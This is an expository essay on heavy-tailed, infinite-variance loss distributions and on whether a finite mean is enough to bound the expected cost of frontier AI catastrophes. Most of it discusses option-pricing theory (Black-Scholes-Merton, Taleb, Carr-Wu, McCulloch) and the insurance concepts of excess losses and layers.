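# Infinite-variance, finite-mean loss distributions and the expected cost of frontier AI catastrophes

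## Heavy tails, excess losses and what it means to bound an expected cost

The expected cost of a catastrophe is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Governments and insurers use it to decide what prevention is worth and what to charge for cover. It is fairly easy to calculate for house fires, because no single fire is large compared with the total. For other kinds of loss, a few events can make up most of the total. Cummins, Lewis and Phillips (1999) report in *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance Contracts against Catastrophic Loss* that insured catastrophe losses in the United States between 1988 and 1994 exceeded the total for the previous twenty-one years, and that most of the 1988 to 1994 losses came from one hurricane and one earthquake. Statisticians describe such losses with heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are rare but much more likely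 than under a bell curve.

Losses from catastrophes caused by frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, may well be heavy-tailed too. If so, it matters how heavy the tail is. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite mean, while others have a finite mean but infinite variance. A trader can still price an option when the underlying asset has infinite variance, provided its mean is finite. For AI catastrophes, however, knowing that the mean loss is finite does not by itself put a useful limit on the expected cost.

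### Mean, variance and the power-law tail

The mean of a quantity is its probability-weighted average. For a fair die it is 3.5. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, about 2.9 for the die, and its square root is the standard deviation. The mean and variance summarize a quantity well when its values cluster. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives human height as an example. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American towns and cities the same ratio is at least 150,000, so the idea of a "typical" town is much less helpful.

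City sizes roughly follow a power law. Write P(X > x) for the probability that a loss X is larger than x. The loss has a power-law tail if, for large x, this probability is roughly a constant times x^(−α). The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, allow the constant to vary slowly with x, which makes no difference to the arguments below.) The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss θ and follows the power law exactly from there upwards:

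P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x at or above θ.

Doubling the size of a loss halves the chance of exceeding it when α = 1 and cuts that chance to a quarter when α = 2.

A rough argument shows where the mean comes from and when it becomes infinite. We can sort the possible losses into bands, each covering losses twice as large as the one before (θ to 2θ, 2θ to 4θ, and so on). From one band to the next, the losses double while the probability shrinks by a factor of 2^α, so each band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the band below it. That factor is 0.71 at α = 1.5, so the contributions shrink quickly, and 0.93 at α = 1.1, so they shrink slowly. At α = 1 every band adds the same amount, and below 1 the higher bands add more than the lower ones, so the mean is infinite in both cases.

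The exact calculation needs one integral. Differentiating the formula above gives the probability density, f(x) = αθ^α x^(−α−1). The mean is the integral of x·f(x) from θ to infinity:

mean = αθ^α ∫ x^(−α) dx = αθ^α [x^(1−α)/(1−α)], between θ and infinity.

If α is above 1, the term x^(1−α) vanishes as x grows, and only the lower end remains, which leaves

mean = θα/(α−1).

If α is below 1 the same term grows without limit, and at α = 1 the integral is a logarithm, which also grows without limit. So the mean exists only for α above 1. The variance requires the average of x², which puts one more power of x under the integral and shifts the condition up by one. For α above 2 the average square is θ²α/(α−2); at 2 or below it is infinite, and so is the variance. The range in dispute is therefore α above 1 and at most 2, where the mean is finite and the variance is not. (Newman's exponent belongs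 to the density and is one larger than α, so the same range there runs from 2 to 3.)

Newman explains that every sample of losses has a finite average even when the distribution's mean is infinite, but these averages vary enormously between samples, so one is no guide to the next. If the mean is finite and only the variance is infinite, the law of large numbers still holds, and sample averages settle down to the true mean as the sample grows. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the law does not require a finite variance, although finite higher moments speed the convergence.

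### An illustrative catastrophe

Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that its cost follows a Pareto distribution starting at $10 billion. Insurers call the 1% the frequency and the size of the loss the severity. The expected cost per year is the frequency times the mean severity. These values only illustrate how the tail index affects the expected cost when everything else stays the same, and none of them is an estimate.

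| Tail index α | Variance | Median severity | Mean severity | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of catastrophes | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | finite | $13 billion | $16.7 billion | 6% | $167 million |
| 1.5 | infinite | $16 billion | $30 billion | 22% | $300 million |
| 1.1 | infinite | $19 billion | $110 billion | 66% | $1.1 billion |
| 1.01 | infinite | $20 billion | $1,010 billion | 96% | $10.1 billion |
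| 0.8 | infinite | $24 billion | infinite | no finite total | infinite |

The median, the loss that half of all catastrophes stay below, hardly moves. Somebody who lived through one or two of these events could easily see much the same thing under any row of the table, while the mean went from $16.7 billion to infinity. The difference sits in events that almost never happen. At α = 1.1, the worst 1% of catastrophes supply about two thirds of the mean, and their average cost is about $7.2 trillion. (That average is the expected shortfall at 1%: the average loss in the worst given percentage of cases.)

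The expected cost is also far more sensitive to the tail index than to the frequency. Misjudging the frequency by a factor of two changes the expected cost by the same factor, whereas taking α to be 1.1 when it is 1.01 understates the expected cost by a factor of nine.

### Excess losses

Real losses seldom follow a Pareto curve all the way down, so it would be awkward if the argument needed them to. It needs only the tail. Choose a high threshold K, ignore every loss below it, and look at the excess X − K of those that remain. For a very wide class of distributions, the excess over a rising threshold comes closer and closer to a single family, the generalized Pareto distribution:

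P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Chen and Wang trace this theorem to work by Balkema, de Haan and Pickands in the 1970s. The parameter β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index α = 1/ξ. A finite mean then requires ξ below 1, and a finite variance requires ξ below 1/2. Papers on catastrophe data often report ξ, and a reader has to take its reciprocal to compare it with α.

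For a Pareto loss the fit is exact, with β = K/α, and the average excess is K/(α−1), which grows in proportion to the threshold K. If α = 1.5, for illustration, a catastrophe that has already cost $100 billion will cost a further $200 billion on average, and one that has already cost $1 trillion will cost a further $2 trillion on average.

Insurance companies sell contracts on this quantity. An excess-of-loss contract pays the part of a loss X above K, and nothing if X stays below K. The payment is written (X − K)+, where the plus sign means that a negative value is replaced by zero. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price K on a later date. If the asset is then worth S, the holder gains S − K when S is above K and otherwise lets the option lapse, so the payoff is (S − K)+. This is the insurance payment with the asset price S in place of the loss X, which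 is why a theorem about options has a bearing on the cost of catastrophes.

Contracts with an upper limit also resemble options. Cummins and colleagues studied a proposal for the US government to cover the insurance industry's disaster losses between $25 billion and $50 billion. A $40 billion hurricane would trigger $15 billion of cover, and a $55 billion one would trigger the full $25 billion. Insurers would call this a layer, and options traders would call it a call spread, since the payment equals (X − 25)+ minus (X − 50)+, the payoff from buying a call at 25 and selling one at 50.

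Layers also give a quick way to work out the expected excess. Slice the cover above K into very thin layers. The slice between x and x + dx pays dx whenever the loss gets past it, so its expected payment is P(X > x) dx, and adding up the slices gives

expected excess above K = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from K to infinity = K(θ/K)^α/(α−1) for a Pareto loss.

The expected payment on unlimited cover again has α − 1 in the denominator. It is finite if and only if the mean loss is finite, and raising the threshold does not change that. In the running example, the expected annual payment on cover above $100 billion is about $2 million at α = 2.5, $63 million at α = 1.5 and $794 million at α = 1.1.

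Actuaries call this expected payment the pure premium, as *GEMAct* (2023), a paper on software for pricing reinsurance, explains. Customers normally pay more than this. A premium rule is any formula that calculates the price from the loss distribution, usually by adding a loading for risk. The distinction between pure premium and price caused a long argument among actuaries. Wacek (1997), in *Application of the Option Market Paradigm to the Solution of Insurance Problems*, argued from the shared payoff that the pricing mathematics of options and excess insurance is "basically the same". Mildenhall (2000), in a discussion under the same title, objected that the two prices have different bases, because the seller of an option can hedge by trading the underlying share, while an insurer has no such asset to trade and relies on pooling many independent risks. Wacek (2005) conceded the point about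 the formulas.

### Three meanings of "bound"

Bounding a catastrophic risk can mean putting a limit on the probability of a large loss, on the expected cost, or on the largest possible loss. A limit on one of these may imply little about the others.

Every row of the table above has the same 1% chance of catastrophe, yet the expected cost ranges from $167 million a year to infinity. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the general version. Many people estimate the expected harm beyond a threshold K as K times the probability of passing it. Under a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, this is nearly right for large K. Under a power law with a finite mean, the true figure is larger by a factor that approaches α/(α−1), which is 3 at α = 1.5 and 11 at α = 1.1. Traders make the same distinction between a binary option, which pays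 a fixed sum if an event happens, and an ordinary call, which pays more the further the price rises. A forecast that "a disaster" has a 1% chance is like the binary option because it leaves out the size of the loss.

A limit on the largest loss does more, because a quantity that cannot exceed a fixed ceiling always has a finite mean. Reinsurance contracts usually cap the payment, and *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) notes that the cap eases the problem of estimating the far tail. But the problem remains. When Cummins and colleagues priced the $25 to $50 billion layer, they fitted four different curves to the same 67 American hurricanes and earthquakes. The Pareto curve had a tail index of about 0.33 and therefore an infinite mean, but it gave a finite expected payment on the layer of $3.6 billion a year. The lightest-tailed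 curve gave $244 million, about a fifteenth as much, even though the contract could never pay more than $25 billion on one event.

They thought the Pareto tail was too heavy for the data and preferred the other three curves, which agreed to within a factor of about 1.5. But when they used a commercial simulation that produced three times as many events a year as the historical record, the two curves they liked best gave $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion. A cap guarantees a finite estimate, but narrowing it took judgements about the shape of the tail and the frequency of events.

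A decision-relevant bound is a range for the expected cost narrow enough that the right choice is the same at both ends. How narrow it must be depends on the choice. Suppose a safety programme would remove the whole risk in the running example, and is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss. At $100 million a year it passes under every row, because no catastrophe in the example costs less than $10 billion, and 1% of that is $100 million. Approving it therefore doesn't require knowing the tail index α. At $500 million a year, the programme is worth buying only if α is below 1.25. An analyst who knew only that α lies between 1.1 and 1.5 could bound the expected cost between $300 million and $1.1 billion, but couldn't tell whether the programme was worth buying at that price.

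The lower end of the range was easy to get, but the upper end is difficult. If α is above 1, the expected cost is finite, but knowing this puts no upper limit on it, because the mean grows without bound as α falls towards 1. Published estimates of α for other kinds of catastrophe fall on both sides of 1, so even finiteness is open to doubt. An option trader can tolerate an infinite variance as long as the mean is finite. Whether someone deciding how much to spend against an AI catastrophe can do the same depends on whether they can use a market price, a record of past losses, a physical ceiling or other evidence to distinguish the $300 million row of the table from the $10 billion one.

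## The case that a price needs only a finite mean

The standard theory of option pricing needs a finite variance because it sets an option's price from the cost of hedging it. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the theory in 1973, and Robert Merton, who had contributed to it, published his own paper that year. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former option trader, argues that the variance matters only to their method of hedging, and that traders can price options without it. In *Unique Option Pricing Measure With Neither Dynamic Hedging nor Complete Markets* (2014; published in *European Financial Management* in 2015), Taleb gives a short proof and concludes that options "can be priced using infinite variance (finite mean) distributions".

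### Where the variance comes in

The seller of a call loses money when the share price rises, and can offset the loss by owning some of the shares. The right number of shares is the call's delta, which is how much the call gains when the share price rises by a dollar. Delta changes with the share price, so the seller keeps buying shares as the price goes up and selling them as it goes down. If the seller can trade continuously, and the price never jumps and has a known volatility, the shares minus the money borrowed to buy them end up worth exactly what the call pays. The starting cost of this strategy is then the only possible price for the call, because at any other price a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference without risk. Neuberger (2023), in *The Black-Scholes paper*, lists the seven assumptions in the original article and reduces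 them to two: a forward market without trading costs, and a forward price that moves continuously with constant volatility.

Suppose a share trades at $100, a call on it has a strike of $100, and the standard deviation of the share's return until expiry is 10%. With interest rates at zero, the Black-Scholes-Merton formula gives the call a price of about $4 and a delta of 0.52, so the seller hedges by holding 0.52 shares. If the share rises by $1 before the seller can adjust the hedge, the call gains 54 cents and the seller's shares gain 52 cents, so the seller loses 2 cents. For small moves, this loss grows with the square of the move, and it occurs whether the share rises or falls. The seller also gains a little each day as the option loses value with time. At the Black-Scholes-Merton price, these daily gains offset the expected losses from the share's moves. Those losses depend on the average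 squared move, which is the variance, so this calculation requires the variance to be finite.

If the share price jumps overnight from $100 to $150, the call gains $46 and the seller's shares gain $26. The seller loses the $20 difference, which is five times what the option sold for. The seller could not adjust the holding along the way because the share never traded at the prices in between.

Taleb treats this failure as general in his 2020 book. He expands the change in the hedged position as a series in powers of the price move. The theory holds only if every term after the square fades away, but under a power law the average of any power above α is infinite. He simulates 3,000 days of daily hedging with a tail index of 3 and concludes that with power-law tails the method "removes no risk". That conclusion is too strong for α = 3. A call can't gain more than the share does, so for very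 large jumps the loss grows in proportion to the jump, not its square. In the example, a move fifty times larger caused a loss about a thousand times larger, where the square would have given 2,500. With α at 2 or below, though, even a loss proportional to the jump has infinite variance, and the argument that hedging makes the option riskless fails.

Few people defend continuous hedging as a description of practice. Neuberger, who admires the theory, calls the strategy a theoretical construct. Cifuentes and Charlin (2024) report in *Further Reflections Based on the Black–Scholes (B-S) Model* that the formula's prices often differ from market prices, although traders still find delta and related measures useful for managing everyday risk. According to a chapter by Taleb and Espen Haug, traders enter a different volatility for each strike so that the formula's output matches the prices they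 see. Used this way, the formula can reproduce any distribution, including one with infinite variance.

### From a forward price to a distribution

Taleb's proof uses positions that a dealer sets up once and holds until expiry, so it doesn't require continuous trading. It covers European options, which holders can exercise only on the expiry date.

The argument starts with a forward, an agreement today on the price at which an asset will be sold later. Pricing one requires no forecast. If a share costs $100, pays no dividend, and the interest rate is 5%, the one-year forward price must be $105. If it were $108, a dealer could borrow $100, buy the share, agree to sell it forward, and have $3 left after repaying the loan. From here on, the interest rate is assumed to be zero, as in Taleb's proof. This assumption removes the discounting and changes nothing else.

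Options connect to the forward through put-call parity. A put is the right to sell at the strike price K, so it pays (K − S)+, where S is the share price at expiry. Suppose a trader buys a call and sells a put, both with a strike of $110. If the share ends at $130, the call pays $20 and the put pays nothing. If it ends at $90, the call pays nothing and the trader owes $20 on the put. The result is S − 110 either way, which is also what a trader gets by agreeing today to buy the share for $110. The two positions must therefore cost the same:

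C(K) − P(K) = F − K,

where C and P are the prices of the call and the put and F is the forward price. With a forward price of $100 and a call at $4, the put has to cost $14. Hertrich, in *A Cautionary Note on the Put-Call Parity under an Asset Pricing Model*, points out that parity is free of assumptions about the distribution, because the payoffs match at every possible share price. Hertrich credits the first formal statement to Stoll in 1969, but Haug and Taleb found the rule in a trading manual of 1904, whose author, S. A. Nelson, described how a dealer turns calls into puts by trading the share against them.

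The second ingredient is the call spread. A trader who buys a call at $200 and sells one at $201 receives $1 if the share ends above $201, nothing if it ends below $200, and something in between otherwise. Suppose the spread costs 6.8 cents. The buyer is paying 6.8 cents for a dollar that arrives only if the share ends above about $200, so it is natural to read 6.8% as the probability of that event. Strikes closer together, with the quantity scaled up so that the payment stays at $1, give a sharper figure. In the limit it is the slope of the call price with its sign reversed:

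Q(S > K) = −dC/dK.

Breeden and Litzenberger showed in 1978 that the prices of option spreads reveal a whole distribution in this way. The letter Q indicates that these probabilities come from prices. Economists call them a risk-neutral measure, meaning a set of probabilities under which market prices equal discounted expected payoffs. They can differ from real-world frequencies because people will pay extra for a dollar that arrives in bad times.

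Put spreads give a probability of ending below each strike, and parity makes these probabilities agree with those from the calls. Under parity, the call price minus the put price equals F − K. Raising the strike by a dollar lowers F − K by a dollar, so the fall in the call price and the rise in the put price must add up to a dollar. Dividing these price changes by the change in the strike gives the probability of ending above K from the calls and below K from the puts, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Since this holds at every strike, calls and puts share one distribution.

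For any share price S, (S − K)+ minus (K − S)+ equals S − K. Averaging both sides under Q shows that the call price minus the put price equals the mean of S, minus K. By put-call parity, this difference is also F − K, so the mean of the distribution is the forward price, F.

Parity requires a finite mean. A put can never pay more than its strike, so its expected payoff is finite under any distribution. A call has no such limit, and its expected payoff, like the expected payment on unlimited insurance cover, is finite exactly when the mean is. If the mean were infinite, the call would have an infinite price and the put a finite one, and no forward price could satisfy parity. The proof never squares a price or a price move, so it does not require a finite variance.

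For example, suppose the forward price is $100 and the share price at expiry has a Pareto distribution under Q, with its minimum chosen so that the mean is also $100.

| Tail index α | Variance | Call at $100 | Put at $100 | Call at $200 | Call at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | finite | $18.59 | $18.59 | $6.57 | $0.59 |
| 1.5 | infinite | $38.49 | $38.49 | $27.22 | $12.17 |
| 1.1 | infinite | $71.53 | $71.53 | $66.74 | $56.82 |

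Like the first row, the two rows with infinite variance satisfy parity at every strike, and a trader facing any one of these price lists could not find a riskless profit in it. (The 6.8-cent spread above comes from the row for α = 1.5.) But all three rows have the same forward price, so the forward price cannot be used to determine which list is right. Taleb acknowledges in a footnote that option prices "are not unique in the absolute sense". The word "unique" in his title refers to the distribution, which is unique only once there is a price for a call at every strike.

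Taleb needs less from the market than Black, Scholes and Merton do. They require costless trading in the share at every moment until expiry, whereas he requires a forward for a single date and reasonably cheap trading in options. His proof still holds if the forward price differs from its arbitrage value, for instance because regulations make it hard to borrow, as long as the mean is set to the forward price at which people actually trade. If an exchange lists only some strikes, the distribution between two neighbouring strikes is uncertain, but the probabilities on either side confine it to a narrow range. Taleb also reports from experience that market makers can add strikes on request.

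The price of the call with the highest quoted strike fixes the total expected payment above that strike, but not how much of it comes from moderately high prices of the underlying asset and how much from enormous ones. There is no quote at a higher strike to narrow this down, so anyone pricing a call further out has to assume a shape for the tail.

### Pricing beyond the last quote

The shape that Taleb, Yarckin and colleagues (2019), in *Tail Option Pricing Under Power Laws*, assume is the power law. If the price of the underlying asset has a power-law tail above some level l, a call with a strike K above that level costs

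C(K) = K^(1−α) l^α/(α−1).

This is the formula for the expected insurance payment above a threshold, with l in place of the minimum loss θ. Estimating l would be awkward, but taking the ratio of two such prices removes it:

C(K₂) = (K₂/K₁)^(1−α) C(K₁).

A trader picks an option that already has a market price, which the paper calls the anchor, and multiplies its price by a factor. The anchor's price already reflects everything needed about the mean, the volatility and the rest of the distribution, so the only other input is α.

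Suppose the anchor costs $5 and the trader wants to price a call with a strike ten times as high. At α = 3, the multiplier is 10^(−2), or 1%, and the distant call costs 5 cents. At α = 1.5, the multiplier is 32% and the call costs $1.58. At α = 1.1, the multiplier is 79% and the call costs $3.97, only about a fifth less than the anchor. As α approaches 1, the price hardly falls as the strike rises.

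The multiplier for a tenfold strike rises smoothly as α falls past 2, where the variance becomes infinite. It is 7.9% at α = 2.1, 10% at 2 and 12.6% at 1.9. A trader using the rule could not tell from the prices that the variance had become infinite, and would have no reason to care. Taleb and colleagues state that the only requirement is α above 1. For the wider claim about option pricing, they cite Taleb's 2009 article *Finiteness of variance is irrelevant in the practice of quantitative finance*.

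In the same calculation, the price depends heavily on α. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 multiplied the price of the distant call by 2.5. The rule takes α as given, and Taleb and colleagues suggest getting it by fitting distributions or "simply from experience", and add that it should not fluctuate much. That may be reasonable for shares and share indices, which have long daily records. Taleb and colleagues also check that the power-law prices join market prices for nearer strikes without creating a riskless profit, which somewhat restricts the choice of α.

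For traded assets they prefer a version in which the percentage return has the power-law tail, so K − S₀, the distance between the strike and today's price, replaces K in the ratio. Giving the logarithm of the return a power-law tail instead leads to infinite call prices. Puts need a longer formula because a price can't fall below zero.

Taleb and colleagues tried the put formula on options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, using settlement prices from 31 December 2018. They started from the prices of puts nearer the current index, calculated what the more distant puts should cost at α = 2.75, and compared the results with market prices. The market prices followed a power law, but with a larger α, meaning a thinner tail. At α = 2.75, the formula makes a put 20% below the index worth about 27% of one 10% below it, compared with 12% at α = 4. Judged by α = 2.75, the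 most distant puts were therefore cheap relative to the nearer ones, and Taleb and colleagues use this to attack research that finds such options overpriced.

The comparison gives little support to the claim about variance. It covers a single day and uses α = 2.75, where the variance is finite, so it doesn't test the disputed range. If the true tail index was higher than 2.75, the puts weren't cheap. All five co-authors are also affiliated with Universa Investments, a fund that trades tail options and stands to gain if investors believe these are underpriced. They say plainly that the method compares one option's price with another's and can't show that either is mispriced in absolute terms. The rule is derived with elementary calculus and doesn't depend on the result of the S&P 500 comparison.

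### Objections, and what the proof establishes

The published criticism concerns an earlier version of the argument. As Neuberger describes, any competent student before 1973 could write down a call's discounted expected payoff by assuming a distribution for the share price and guessing the share's growth rate and the discount rate. The resulting formula looks just like the Black-Scholes-Merton one, except that it contains those two guesses. In *The Illusion of Dynamic Replication* (2005), Derman and Taleb argued that traders can remove the guesses without continuous hedging. A call minus a put is a forward, whose price is known, so put-call parity forces both rates to take the values that reproduce that price.

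Ruffino and Treussard (2006), in *Derman and Taleb's The Illusions of Dynamic Replication*, replied that this could have produced the right formula only by accident. They mainly objected that Derman and Taleb discounted the call and the put at the same fixed rate. Under the capital asset pricing model, the standard account of how investors are paid for bearing risk, an asset's discount rate depends on how it moves with the market. A call on a typical share gains when the market rises and a put gains when it falls, so investors should demand a high return on the call and a low one on the put. Both returns should also change as the share price moves.

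Haug and Taleb answered that they had never met a practitioner who used such discount rates, and compared their critics to scientists who lecture birds on how to fly. This is a weak reply to a point of logic. The 2014 proof is a better one because it never takes an expected payoff under real-world probabilities, and so doesn't need a risk-adjusted discount rate. The forward price and the option prices already include whatever investors charge for risk, and so do the probabilities in Q, which come from those prices.

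That answers the objection, but by proving a narrower claim. Someone who has real-world probabilities for the share price but no option quotes still can't derive a price from them without deciding how much to add for risk, so Ruffino and Treussard's complaint holds in that case.

The theorem also doesn't help us estimate the real-world average from prices. Suppose most investors expect a $100 share to be worth $108 in a year. With interest at 5%, the forward price is still $105, and so is the mean of Q, which is the mean in the theorem. Traders can look up this number, but it would stay at $105 even if investors came to expect $120, as long as the share price stayed at $100.

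Neuberger defends Black, Scholes and Merton on the grounds that they showed what the price of an option must be, while their predecessors had shown only what it ought to be from somebody's point of view. Given a share price and a volatility, their argument can price even the first option written on a share, which the newer proof cannot do. Parity and call spreads only relate option prices to one another and to the forward, so they cannot price that first option, as the three price lists in the table illustrate. But the stronger result depends on continuous hedging, which fails when the share price jumps. Neuberger himself notes that even in theory it works only for a trader who uses the right volatility, which nobody knows in advance, whereas put-call parity involves a few definite trades that anyone can carry out.

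Taleb readily accepts the narrower result because he thinks it matches what traders do. In his chapter with Haug, he distinguishes a price from a valuation. A valuation requires a theory of how likely outcomes are, whereas a trader's price only has to be compatible with the other prices in the market, so that nobody can assemble trades on which the trader is certain to lose. Taleb and Haug write that traders who sell options on rare events "do not estimate the odds" and respond instead to supply and demand. This is a strength within a market, because a dealer can buy one option, sell another, and profit from the difference without knowing the true probability of a crash.

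The proof shows that if people trade a forward on an asset and quote calls and puts across a range of strikes, a single distribution can account for all those prices, and that this distribution needs a finite mean but not a finite variance. I see no good reason to doubt that much.

The proof assumes that a forward exists, and Taleb writes that without one "it is futile to discuss standard option pricing". He and Haug imagine a trader alone on a desert island who has to price an option with no forward market and hold it until expiry. They concede that this trader would need a genuine valuation and would be wise to keep the position very small. Anyone pricing losses from AI catastrophes faces much the same problem, since nobody trades a forward on them.

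## The objection that heavy-tailed returns make option prices infinite, and the answers to it

Taleb's proof requires a distribution with a finite mean. Some leading economists of the 1960s and 1970s doubted that heavy-tailed distributions could have one. Their objection is mathematically sound when the logarithm of the price has a power-law upper tail, a much stronger assumption than a power-law tail in the price itself.

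### Heavy tails in a price and in its logarithm

People in finance usually measure price changes by the log return, X = ln(S/S₀), where S₀ is today's price and S is the price at expiry. A log return of 0.01 is a rise of about 1%, and a log return of 10 multiplies the price by about 22,000.

If S has a power-law tail with α between 1 and 2, its variance is infinite and its mean is finite. Now suppose that X has the power-law tail instead, so that P(X > x) is roughly Cx^(−α). Whenever X is above x, the price is above S₀e^x, and therefore

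E[S] ≥ S₀e^x · P(X > x) ≈ CS₀ · e^x x^(−α) for every large x,

and e^x x^(−α) → ∞ as x → ∞, whatever the value of α.

The mean price is infinite because an exponential grows faster than any power. This is true even when the log return has a finite variance, as it does at a tail index of 3.

Suppose the log return on a $100 share exceeds x with probability 0.001 × x^(−1.5), for x of 1 or more. The share then has about a 3.2 in 100,000 chance of passing $2.2 million (x = 10), which adds at least about $70 to its mean price. It has about a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of passing $49 billion (x = 20), which adds at least $540,000. The contribution grows because the price rises by a factor of 22,000 between those two points, while the probability falls by a factor of less than three.

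Conversely, if a price has a power-law tail of index α, the tail of its log return falls like e^(−αx), which someone who studies only log returns would not call a fat tail.

### From cotton prices to five-minute warrants

The problem began with *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), in which Mandelbrot found that the sample variance of changes in the log price of cotton did not converge as he added more days of data. He proposed replacing the normal distribution with the wider family of stable distributions, which Paul Lévy had described in 1925. The sum of two independent draws from a stable distribution has the same shape as a single draw, apart from its location and scale, so daily and monthly price changes look alike under this model. The normal distribution has a tail index, α, of 2. Every other stable distribution has an α below 2 and an infinite variance. A second parameter,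 β, runs from −1 to 1 and sets the skewness.

Mandelbrot applied these distributions to the logarithm of the price, which keeps the price from going negative but makes the expected price infinite for most values of β. Samuelson (1965) pointed this out in a parenthesis in *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing* and ruled the distributions out. (A warrant is a call that the company itself issues.) Merton (1976) raised the same objection in a footnote to *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* and doubted whether the interest rate could stay finite in such a market. Samuelson also leaned towards Merton's conjecture that, under these distributions, a call with five minutes to run would be worth "100 percent of the common", meaning the full price of the share. McCulloch (2003) quotes this conjecture in *The Risk-Neutral Measure and Option Pricing under Log-Stable Uncertainty*.

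That result continues a pattern in the Pareto price lists above, though it sounds absurd. As α falls to 1, the price of even a far out-of-the-money call climbs towards the full price of the share. If most of a share's expected value comes from enormous prices, subtracting the strike makes little difference.

### Cutting off the tail

McCauley, Gunaratne and Bassler show in *Linear vs. Nonlinear Diffusion and Martingale Option Pricing* that the integral for the price of a call option diverges when log returns have fat tails. Assuming a limit on how high the asset's price can rise would make the integral finite, but they reject this fix because the result is so sensitive to the limit chosen that one can predict "essentially any option price".

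They give no figures, but we can calculate some for the $100 share. The table shows the expected payoff of a call with a $272 strike when the share price cannot exceed a given multiple of $100. In each row, the payoff under the lowest cutoff is set to 1.

| Where the power law applies | Cutoff at 100 times | Cutoff at 10,000 times | Cutoff at 1,000,000 times | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return, tail index 1.5 | 1 | 28 | 1,400 | infinite |
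| Price, α = 1.1 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.39 | 3.30 |
| Price, α = 1.5 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The criticism is right about log returns but wrong about a price with α = 1.5, where the cutoff hardly matters once it is high enough. At α = 1.1 the criticism is partly right, because even a cutoff at a million times today's price removes more than a quarter of the value.

McCauley and colleagues also argue that traders ignore fat tails. Their evidence is that an exponential distribution of log returns reproduces traders' prices. But they also say that an exponential tail in the log return is a fat tail in the price, so their evidence is compatible with the power law that Taleb and colleagues use.

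Physicists had already tried a gentler cutoff, the truncated Lévy model. The log return follows a stable distribution over the range of ordinary moves, and an extra factor e^(−λx) shrinks the tail further out. Matacz (1997), in *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process*, derived a version of the Black-Scholes formula from such a model and noted that it "would not be possible without the truncation". The mean price is finite if λ is at least 1, since the extra factor then cancels the growth of e^x. The truncation gives the price itself a power-law tail with an index of about λ, so the finite-mean condition becomes a condition on λ.

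The cutoff is also hard to measure. Matacz fitted the model to point changes in the main Australian share index and found a tail index of about 1.2 and a cutoff scale (1/λ) of 80 points. Fitting only the rises gave a scale of 41 points, and fitting only the falls gave 122, because the falls included the 1987 crash, when the index lost 520 points.

### Carr and Wu: a heavy tail only on the downside

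Mandelbrot had noticed that when β is at either extreme, one of the two tails stops following a power law and shrinks even faster than a normal tail. Carr and Wu (2002), in *The Finite Moment Log Stable Process and Option Pricing*, built a pricing model on this property by setting β to −1. At α = 1.5, the chance of a log return above x falls roughly like e^(−cx³), where c is a positive constant, and this decline easily outweighs the growth of e^x.

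The lower tail keeps its power law, so the log return still has an infinite variance. This doesn't make the mean price infinite, because a price can't fall below zero. A log return of −10 takes a $100 share to half a cent, so the owner loses almost the whole $100, and a log return of −20 can add only a fraction of a cent to the loss. Carr and Wu prove that the average of every positive power of the price is finite. Samuelson's parenthesis was too sweeping because it made no exception for this case, even though his formula included β.

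They wanted to explain a puzzle in options on the S&P 500. The volatilities implied by market prices are higher for low strikes than for high ones, a pattern known as the smirk. If log returns were independent and had a finite variance, the central limit theorem would make their sum approach a normal distribution over long periods, and the smirk would flatten as maturity increased. In prices from April 1999 to May 2000, it didn't flatten at maturities up to two years, the longest in the data. The smirk steepened significantly with maturity on 195 of 289 days and flattened significantly on none.

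Carr and Wu refitted their model every day and found an average α of 1.56. Their two-parameter model had less than half the mean squared pricing error of one established rival and a quarter of that of Merton's jump model. A model with jumps and changing volatility had an error 60% below theirs, but it needed seven parameters and a daily estimate of current volatility. Carr and Wu prefer their own model because it is simpler, but they accept that the larger one would be better if returns begin to look normal beyond two years.

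This is good evidence that infinite-variance log returns can coexist with sensible option prices. However, the price in this model has a finite variance, so it isn't an example of Taleb's case. Carr and Wu say that the device doesn't suit currency options. McCulloch explains that it can't in general, because if the dollar price of a euro is skewed downwards, the euro price of a dollar must be skewed upwards.

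### McCulloch: finite prices with an infinite real-world mean

Samuelson and Merton assumed that an infinite expected price rules out a model of returns. McCulloch (1978), in *Continuous Time Processes with Stable Increments*, replied that economists had known otherwise since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli explained why nobody would pay an unlimited sum for a gamble with an infinite expected prize. Bernoulli's reason was that an extra dollar is worth less to someone already rich, so the largest prizes add little to the gamble's value.

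McCulloch's 2003 paper turns this reply into a method for pricing options. An asset's future price in dollars is the value people then place on one more unit of it, U_A, divided by the value they place on one more dollar, U_N. Both values are uncertain today. The forward price is E[U_A]/E[U_N], which can be finite even when the expected future price, E[U_A/U_N], is infinite. To get the risk-neutral measure, McCulloch multiplies the real-world probability of each price by the average of U_N when that price occurs, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

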